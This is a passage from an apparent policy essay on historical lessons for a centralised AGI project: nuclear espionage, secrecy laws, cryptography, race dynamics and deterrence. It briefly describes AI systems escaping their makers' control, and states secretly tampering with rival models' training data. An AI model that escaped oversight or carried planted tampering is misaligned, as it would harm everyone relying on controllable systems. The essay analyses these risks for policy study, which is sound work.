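The exception proved useful in the summer of 1944. Segrè's group had found that the atoms in reactor-made plutonium split spontaneously too often for the simple gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. He could hardly have done this if each group had known only its own part. On a smaller scale, Feynman's computing team, by his account, solved three problems in nine months, and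 then nine in three months once he had permission to tell them what the calculations were for. The team had also changed its methods, so knowing the purpose was probably not the only reason it sped up.

### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union

The openness at Los Alamos also let spies see much of the work. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British scientists, worked on implosion. *Spies*, a page from the laboratory's history, records that he gave sketches of the plutonium bomb to a courier, Harry Gold. He also told Moscow about spontaneous fission in plutonium, which Holloway says was entirely new to the Soviet physicists because they had no plutonium to test. They might otherwise have pursued the gun design and discovered the problem years later.

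Theodore Hall was still a teenager when he volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he went to the Communist Party's office in New York in October 1944 and eventually gave a Soviet contact a report on the Los Alamos scientists and the basic science of implosion. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's but confirmed it, according to OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s from decrypted Soviet cables, but the government never charged him because a trial would have revealed that it could read the cables.

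Estimates of how much time the spying saved the Soviet Union are similar but uncertain. The news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) says that Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, believed Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by veterans of the bomb project, cited estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Holloway thought the spying saved months or even years, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reported.

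The historian John Earl Haynes goes further in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, saying that the Soviets could avoid the American dead ends and needed only a fraction of the cost, time and manpower. The claim about manpower is hard to accept. Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 people in the Soviet project in 1951, about a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. That total is nearly five times the Manhattan Project's peak.

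The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American design, but the project's main constraint was nuclear material. In 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. Problems shut their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. A Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, and Kurchatov estimated that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Espionage may plausibly have saved a year or two, but even with a finished design, the Soviets could not test a bomb until their plants had made enough plutonium. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, adds that the time saved is difficult to measure because the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen information and redid the work themselves.

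The Soviet programme also kept its espionage secret from most of its own scientists. Kurchatov could not tell them where his information came from, so many credited him with remarkable intuition. Others assumed a second Soviet group was working on the same problems. When the truth came out decades later, some of the scientists were upset to learn that results they had thought were their own had come from spies.

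Wellerstein points out that Groves's security force caught none of the Los Alamos spies. Project officials did not know that security had failed. In *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014), Aftergood quotes an internal history from 1944 that claimed prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. The public learned the name of a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. So a security service that reports no thefts may have prevented them or missed them.

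Defenders of Groves, as Wellerstein describes their position, can reply that secrecy was meant to make a rival spend more and wait longer, not to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for ever. By that standard, secrecy had some value despite the leaks, because the Soviets still had to work out most of the production processes themselves.

### Silence as a signal

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, wrote to Stalin urging him to look into a uranium bomb. Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission two years earlier. He had since noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany contained nothing about fission, and inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret (Pais, 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*).

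He was right about the Americans and the British. From 1940 American physicists had voluntarily held back papers on the subject. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, for example, Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California submitted two letters on its discovery of plutonium, but the details did not appear until after the war.

Flerov's letter is often given too much credit for starting the Soviet project. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought only that it may have played some role. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, trace the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports from 1941. Those reports did not prompt immediate action. A British government study showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow that October, but Beria suspected a trap, and the German army was advancing on the city. According to Holloway, Stalin ordered work to begin in September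 1942, after separate information arrived about German research.

Publishing had helped the Soviets too. Before the silence, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had published a paper on how to calculate critical mass, the smallest amount of material that sustains a chain reaction, though he had wondered whether he should. In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Physicists in 1940 could therefore keep publishing and give rivals the physics, or stop and give them a hint. Stopping was less harmful, and the hint would have been smaller if physicists had not been in the habit of publishing everything.

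AI companies already say little about how they train their best models, for commercial reasons, so a government could order them to say less without revealing much. Creating a centralised project would be much harder to hide, because hundreds of well-known researchers would change employers at once and the data centres would be visible in satellite images.

### Restricted Data and secret inventions

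The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets called Restricted Data, which can include information the government does not own. The category covers all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the government has cleared it for release. Such information is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an official to decide that information is secret, and normally applies only to information that the government produces or controls.

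It is unclear how far a court would enforce this law. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

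The category was also awkward for industry. Congress loosened it in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations, though only a few wanted to. A similar rule for AI would cause this problem immediately, because many companies and universities already work on the methods it would cover. A narrow rule for the weights of a few named models would be easier to write.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can respond to a patent application with an order that withholds the patent and restricts what the inventor may disclose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that this can happen even if a private person or company owns the invention entirely and had no government support. The mildest orders only prohibit export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage.

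The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the patent office's figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The video *Your patent sucks* gives 6,543 for fiscal 2025. The government imposed 356 new orders in 2024, up from 45 in 2020. The Navy asked for almost half of them, and the largest group restricted only exports. Few fell on private inventors without government ties, who received between 0 and 29 a year from 2020 to 2024.

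An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely, and inventors must first appeal to the agencies themselves. Inventors can claim compensation, but it may be modest. One couple who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015. Outsiders can't tell whether the government uses the power sensibly, because it has not released its current criteria, as the Federation of American Scientists observed in 2018. The law has an obvious gap for AI companies, since a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never files a patent application.

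### Public-key cryptography

The cost of making uranium and plutonium reinforced atomic secrecy, but cryptography had no similar physical barrier. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it at the time.

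In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the same idea, now called public-key cryptography, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a version of Cocks's method. GCHQ did not acknowledge its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, did not want academics publishing in this field. In July 1977 one of its employees wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, warning that its conferences on cryptography might break the law on arms exports. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers advised Hellman that he could go ahead, and he presented his students' papers for them so that any prosecution would fall on him. In 1978 the NSA had secrecy orders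 placed on two cipher inventions, one by the computer scientist George Davida and the other by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The orders became public, university officials and journalists protested, and the government withdrew both within months. After that the agency settled for asking researchers to submit papers for voluntary review.

British secrecy therefore gave GCHQ a lead of a few years, which it hardly used, and American pressure did not stop the research. The US government had more success controlling products. Until the late 1990s, export rules led American software companies to sell weakened encryption abroad, although the strong methods were publicly available. The government eventually relaxed those rules, in part because online shopping needed good encryption.

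Like Cocks's discovery, an AI method that one group keeps secret may be found by another, because several groups are looking for improvements at the same time. Nobody will rediscover a particular model's weights this way, so keeping weights secret is more useful than keeping methods secret, and it does less harm to science.

### Apollo in public

The Apollo programme mattered as much to American strategy as many weapons did, yet NASA ran it openly. The 1958 law that created the agency required it to share information about its work as widely as practicable. Congress debated NASA's budget every year. Viewers around the world watched the launches live, so a failure would also have been public.

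Openness suited Apollo because the United States wanted the programme to impress other countries, which it could not do in secret. Publishing the plan for a Moon landing also gave Soviet engineers little help, since they still needed a rocket big enough to attempt one. Apollo does not show that a government can safely publish everything about a strategic technology. Even in space, the military hid its first spy satellites behind a supposedly scientific programme called Discoverer.

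Apollo shows how publicity can correct mistakes. In January 1967 a fire in a capsule filled with pure oxygen killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress held hearings within weeks. Senator Walter Mondale revealed that more than a year earlier NASA's programme director had written a scathing review of the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, which NASA had not disclosed to Congress. Engineers redesigned the capsule, and no crew flew in one until 21 months after the fire.

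Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee Soviet cosmonaut, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961, and the Soviet Union hid his death until 1986. Some writers have suggested that the Apollo 1 crew might have survived their 1967 fire had NASA known. I doubt it, since NASA already had reports of oxygen fires in the United States, but other engineers could not learn from the accident while it was secret.

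### Would one AGI project be easier to guard?

Forethought's case for better security under a single AGI project starts with the number of targets. A thief who wants a leading model can attack whichever project is weakest, so fewer projects mean fewer security systems that might fail. If three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 27 per cent. A single project could be more than twice as likely to lose its weights as any one of the companies, and the overall risk of theft would still be slightly lower. It would also have a larger security budget than any of them and access to the government's best defences. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights.

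Forethought raises three objections to this. Some weak points, such as the number of employees and buildings, grow with a project's size, so one very large project could be more exposed than several small ones. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and foreign states might attack it sooner and harder, before its defences were ready. Finally, the government could protect several companies without merging them, either by providing security itself or by making strict standards a condition of operating.

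Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more people would try, and it cannot say which effect is larger. It expects centralising to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-guarded project and would have a stronger motive to do so. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the argument for merging projects, because fear of China is the usual reason for proposing it.

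The Manhattan Project supports the sceptics on one point, because it was a single project with enormous resources and its worst leaks still came from people it had cleared. Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs had known all about it. An AGI project could protect model weights better, because software can let researchers run a model without being able to copy it. It would have more trouble protecting training methods, which researchers can memorise and take with them.

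### What outsiders know about company security

AI companies publish security policies, but outsiders can seldom check whether they follow them. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers but did not claim they would stop the most capable states. Known incidents suggest that this caution was sensible. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of the breach from *The New York Times* a year later. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files on the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms.

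A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A state project that sold its services to the public would face the same problem, however well it guarded its weights.

### Secrecy and outside safety checks

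Tighter secrecy could leave the staff of an AGI project, like the Oak Ridge workers, handling something whose dangers only people elsewhere understood. It could also keep warnings from reaching the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require technical teams to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability listed as dangerous. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

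These channels would keep leaders informed, but they would not help if the leaders were the problem. In that case, employees need legal protection when they take a concern outside the project. One existing law protects some whistleblowers only if they report a "substantial and specific danger". Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, since a researcher may have good grounds for worry long before the danger is specific.

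The government could also give security clearances to independent testers. They could find faults that the project's staff had missed, but they could not publish their evidence, so if the project disputed a finding, Congress and the public would have to decide whom to believe without seeing it. Separate secrecy rules for weights, methods and test results would help. A project could publish how often its model disobeyed instructions in tests without helping anyone to copy it. Results on biological weapons are harder to publish safely, because the details that another scientist would need to check the finding might also help a terrorist work out which questions to ask.

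## Effects on rival projects at home and abroad

Besides keeping its technology secret, a government with its own programme can absorb a rival project, ban it by law, provoke it into starting or speeding up, or leave it alone. The United States absorbed Britain's atomic bomb project in 1943, shut the British out by law in 1946, and by 1947 had helped to provoke a new British project.

A government can forbid projects only where its laws apply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of them could afford to train a leading model today, but some Chinese developers could.

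### Britain and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Britain's atomic bomb project, a rival run by an ally, did a good deal to start the American programme that later absorbed it. In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in the theory of the bomb and sent Washington its findings in a secret study, the MAUD report. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists, and how Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Oliphant told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results, and both men pressed the case in Washington. The British also explained that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before enough of it had split.

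By 1943 the Americans had overtaken the British in developing an atomic bomb, because Britain lacked the resources to build the necessary plants in wartime. Roosevelt and Churchill met at Quebec that August and agreed to combine the work in the United States. They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. Dozens of British scientists moved to American laboratories. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a note promising full collaboration after the war unless both agreed to end it.

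Congress had seen neither document when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant able to produce it in quantity. Companies could still mine uranium ore but needed a licence to sell it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons. The Act cancelled existing patents of that kind and let their owners claim compensation. The Commission could also make holders of other patents in the field license them to competitors.

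These rules met little resistance from business because they mostly forbade companies that did not yet exist. A similar law for AI would outlaw the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Act also barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working, and its secrecy rules cut off information on weapons. Senator McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if Congress had known of the Quebec Agreement. When leading members of Congress learned of it in 1947, they were angry that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for limited sharing of information.

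In January 1947 the prime minister, Clement Attlee, and five of his ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Parliament heard about it 16 months later in a brief answer from the defence minister. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952. The American law strengthened the case for a British bomb, since ministers could no longer expect help from Washington, but it was only part of the reason. Attlee's government had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, and several ministers wanted the bomb for its prestige.

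Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act, and the United States and Britain began sharing weapon designs again. The ban on sharing had delayed Britain by a few years at most and made an ally pay to repeat work the Americans had already done.

### Opening the field to private industry in 1954

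The 1946 Act also left the United States without a private nuclear industry. By the early 1950s this looked like a handicap, because other countries were planning nuclear power stations. A small Soviet plant began supplying electricity in June 1954, and Britain opened a much larger one in 1956.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors with a licence. They could use fissile material, though the government owned it until a further law in 1964. They could also patent civilian inventions, but for some years the Atomic Energy Commission could still require them to license important ones.

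The Commission had to offer subsidies to attract companies, and in 1957 Congress limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. The first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in Pennsylvania that December, had a reactor that the government owned. Coal was cheap, so companies might have held back even without the 1946 Act. Still, passing another law was not enough to create the industry that Congress had banned. A government that closed the AI companies and later changed its mind would probably find that their staff and investors had gone elsewhere.

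### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The US government let a private company compete with its project to read the human genome, the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with American government funding and partners in several other countries. It had a budget of about $3 billion and was due to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would do the job by 2001 for a tenth of the cost.

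Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for most of the British share, doubled its funding. That autumn the public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it brought the draft's deadline forward to the spring of 2000. President Clinton announced the two groups' drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

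Celera probably deserves much of the credit for this, but not all of it. Both groups used the same new sequencing machines, which would have made the public project faster anyway. But the race also led the public scientists to put off careful finishing work and produce a draft full of gaps.

The public Human Genome Project competed with Celera mainly by giving its results away. Its laboratories posted new sequences online within a day, so Celera could not charge for exclusive access to them. Celera also used the public data in its own assembly of the genome. Its business of selling genome data did not last, and it released its sequences in 2005. The economist Heidi Williams later found that there was 20 to 30 per cent less follow-on research and product development on genes Celera had controlled.

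Governments could run a public AGI project alongside the companies without closing or buying them, as they did with the Human Genome Project. The genome project could publish everything because a DNA sequence is not dangerous in itself, but a public AGI project that posted its weights online would give them to every adversary.

### Germany's bomb project

The scientists who urged Roosevelt to act believed they were racing Germany, which was reasonable at first. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Four months later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission and the war office set up a project. Ord calls the war something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to develop an atomic bomb.

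The German project never got a reactor working. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Graphite works well if it is very pure, but the Germans measured it wrongly, perhaps because their samples contained impurities, and never found the mistake. They had to use heavy water instead, and the main plant that made it was in occupied Norway. They also mostly arranged their uranium in layers. Szilard had realised in 1939 that a lattice of separate lumps was better, but the Germans did not try one until February 1945. That lattice came very close to a self-sustaining reaction, which the Americans had achieved in December 1942, but Allied troops arrived a few weeks later.

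Even a working reactor would have left the German physicists years from a bomb, because they had no large plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg had told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and the government kept the work small.

Britain had made the same mistake about graphite, but the Americans corrected it. Germany had no friendly rival to check its measurements.

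Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British did so little spying on a project that was a main reason for starting their own. Their fear was sensible in 1939, but they should have checked much sooner whether it was still justified. The Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. It had only a handful, while the United States built hundreds.

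### The Soviet project from 1942 to 1949

After the war American officials underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build a bomb. General Groves thought it might take twenty years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month.

The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939 but gave it much lower priority after the German invasion in 1941. Stalin restarted the work in 1942, but the programme still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, according to Ord. It expanded hugely after Hiroshima.

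Ord explains the change by governments' uncertainty before 1945 about how much a bomb would cost and whether it would take years or decades. He compares the situation to an auction in which every bidder pays but only those who bid enough get anything. The attack on Hiroshima proved that a large enough effort would succeed. The Soviets then took four years, with help from spies, compared with about three years of full effort in the United States.

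The American programme therefore provoked its main rival partly by succeeding. An AGI project would have the same problem as soon as it demonstrated its system, and probably earlier, because companies already show the public what their models can do.

### The case for pooling computing power

Supporters of a single American AGI project often argue that it would increase the country's lead over China. Forethought sets out the argument, though it doubts the conclusion. It has five steps:

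1. Training with more computing power produces more capable AI.
2. Several companies own the American chips, so each can use only a share of them in one training run.
3. Pooling the chips would therefore bring AGI to the United States sooner.
4. China would not speed up by as much, so the American lead would grow.
5. The United States could use the extra time to slow down when AI reaches human level, which is when safety work is most valuable.

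Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

The best public estimate of how much faster a pooled project would be comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a project that spends 0.8 per cent of gross domestic product, the Apollo programme's share at its peak, or about $244 billion a year. Three years of that spending would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations. Berg and Ho also project that, if chip sales keep growing, the United States will have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, enough for a run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

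Berg and Ho's overall figure is 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, which is 10,000 times what GPT-4 needed and about 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could supply this much power by giving the project priority.

Much of that growth does not depend on the government. Berg and Ho found that companies would spend roughly the amount they imagined anyway if the trend in Nvidia's sales continued. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, multiplying computing power by *k* puts a project ahead by log *k* / log 4 years, so pooling would put it between 1 and 1.2 years ahead. They estimate that extra spending and priority for electricity would bring the total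 gain to about two years.

These figures are optimistic in some ways. Companies need many of their chips to serve customers, who would lose service if a project took them all. Developers also usually run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and these must be done in order even with extra chips. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt such a project, would also cut off its supply of chips. A state project can no longer meet their date, because that date assumed three years of spending and the companies still hold their chips separately in late 2026. The estimate of what pooling alone would add is less outdated.

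### What could shrink the lead

Even modest mismanagement would cancel out a year's gain. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic than the companies. Merging the companies would also replace several management teams with one, and the government could not be sure of choosing the best.

Forethought also warns that fewer projects could mean less innovation, and the bomb programmes offer an example. According to Ord, the American and Soviet teams gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium because they had committed too early to one basic design. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other enrichment methods. A centralised AGI project could try several approaches at once, as Groves did, but any chips it used on a second approach would be unavailable for the giant training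 run that was the reason for pooling them.

China could pool its chips too. If both countries multiplied their largest training runs by the same factor, and growth continued at the same rate in both, each would jump ahead by the same amount of time and the gap would not change. Forethought thinks China might even centralise faster. Chessen and Martell point out that China excels at very large construction projects and is adding power generation five times as fast as the United States. They concede that export controls give the United States a clear advantage in chips, though China can partly make up for this by using many older chips. Their worry about power is hard to reconcile with Berg and Ho's view that chips would run short first. If Berg and Ho are right, China would struggle to match a pooled American project as long as the export controls worked.

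Theft would reduce the lead, however large. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If that is even partly true, pooling the chips before fixing security would speed up China's work as well. China might also try to slow the Americans down, and Forethought gives a blockade of Taiwan as an example.

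The United States would also probably not use a larger lead to slow down. Forethought notes that pausing would be politically difficult for a project created to beat China. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether very powerful AI would do what its makers intend. The Manhattan Project did not slow down even after its leaders learned how far behind Germany was.

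### Whether a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence, and argues that those assumptions make racing a mistake. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments know this and act to protect their own survival.

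If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the technology, and if it succeeded, the American lead would disappear. If good security prevented this, China would have a stronger reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the war stayed limited.

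Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid this danger. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might try to hide its progress, but a project that large would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off attacking because it expected to win the race, but then the two countries would be so close that the United States would have no spare time for safety.

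The assumptions also make success more dangerous. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. To gain such an advantage, the system would have to improve so quickly that its makers would have little time to work out how to control it.

#### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the game they use to illustrate this, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

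If one country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, so a 12 per cent chance that the other side will keep its word would be enough.

This encouraging result depends on a country gaining little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be more than one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

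Another example in the same paper requires much more trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too.

Inspections would have to be very good to provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and because they expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They are right about the data centres, but the second claim is doubtful. Companies use their largest data centres to train models that they sell to the public, so an inspector would have to judge what a training run was for.

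The argument in The Manhattan Trap also applies only to people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to change military power gradually can want the United States to stay ahead without expecting China to start a war over it. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on how they expect rivals to react. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would probably lead to extreme escalation, because China would find out about it and would not wait for it to succeed.

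Hendrycks and colleagues call the alternative to a monopoly mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Other countries have a strong reason to stop any country from building a superintelligence, because it would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. They could start with spying and then secretly tamper with the training data or the model. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants, and finally the data centres. Burying the data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and would not stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a country which understands this will not try for a monopoly, and that this deterrence already largely exists.

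"Superintelligence Strategy" does not expect deterrence based on the threat of sabotaging rival AI projects to remain stable by itself. It recommends that governments agree on how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see enough of these sites to avoid false alarms.

States have long sabotaged rival nuclear programmes. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant several times and sank a ferry carrying its stocks. Ord says it is unclear whether Germany ever received enough heavy water for a plutonium bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment. Iran replaced the equipment and continued enriching uranium.

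In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow progress without stopping it permanently. They think deterrence is worth considering but warn that it risks military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous.

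Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless research by a nuclear-armed rival. History supports them, since the sabotage of Norway's heavy-water plant and the Stuxnet attack on Iran both targeted the nuclear programmes of countries that had no nuclear weapons. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not. Rendall and colleagues add that governments might still take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed.

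Rival states would also find it difficult to know when to carry out sabotage, because a training run for a commercial model may look just like an attempt at world domination, while a missile launch is easy to recognise. A single state project would be easier to recognise and would offer fewer targets. The threat of sabotage is therefore more convincing against a centralised project than against several companies, even if the companies' systems are equally dangerous.

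### What is known of a Chinese state project

Much of this argument depends on what China is doing. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese government would probably launch a formidable AGI effort by about 2026 or 2027. As of October 2026, there is no public evidence of a centralised Chinese state project to build AGI.

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Some of these people work for technology companies that benefit from the belief.

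This evidence is limited because a secret project would look much the same from outside in its early stages, and the Chinese government could direct its companies without announcing it. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip, under certain conditions.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race has begun. A centralised American project would be a much stronger signal than speeches, and Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up its own work.

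## Programmes owned by several states

A government that fears provoking rival projects can offer other countries a share in its own. The United States did this with communications satellites in 1964, eighteen years after shutting Britain out of atomic research. The resulting international organisation, Intelsat, owned and ran a worldwide satellite network until 2001. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that governments could build AGI in much the same way.

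### Why the government rejected an AT&T monopoly

In 1960 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) handled almost all international calls from the United States. That summer it told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, that it planned a worldwide satellite system. AT&T wanted to use satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so the system would have needed dozens of satellites and expensive ground stations to track them. Satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, circle the Earth once a day and stay above the same place. Three can cover nearly all of the inhabited world, and their ground stations can be simpler.

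Letting AT&T go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to connect the United States with Europe. But the government also wanted to win poor countries over from the Soviet Union by connecting them, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve them. The State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a sensitive matter. The Defense Department preferred geosynchronous satellites because their ground stations could be small enough for troops to take with them. President Kennedy promised a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech in which he proposed the Moon landing.

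His officials disagreed about who should own it. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the Defense Department favoured private ownership because it expected legislation to take too long, while the State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* describes a similar struggle in Congress between businesses and advocates of public control. Several senators objected that taxpayers had paid for much of the research but AT&T would get the benefits. They held up the bill with a filibuster until the Senate voted to end the debate, which it had not done on any bill since 1927.

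### Who owned and ran COMSAT

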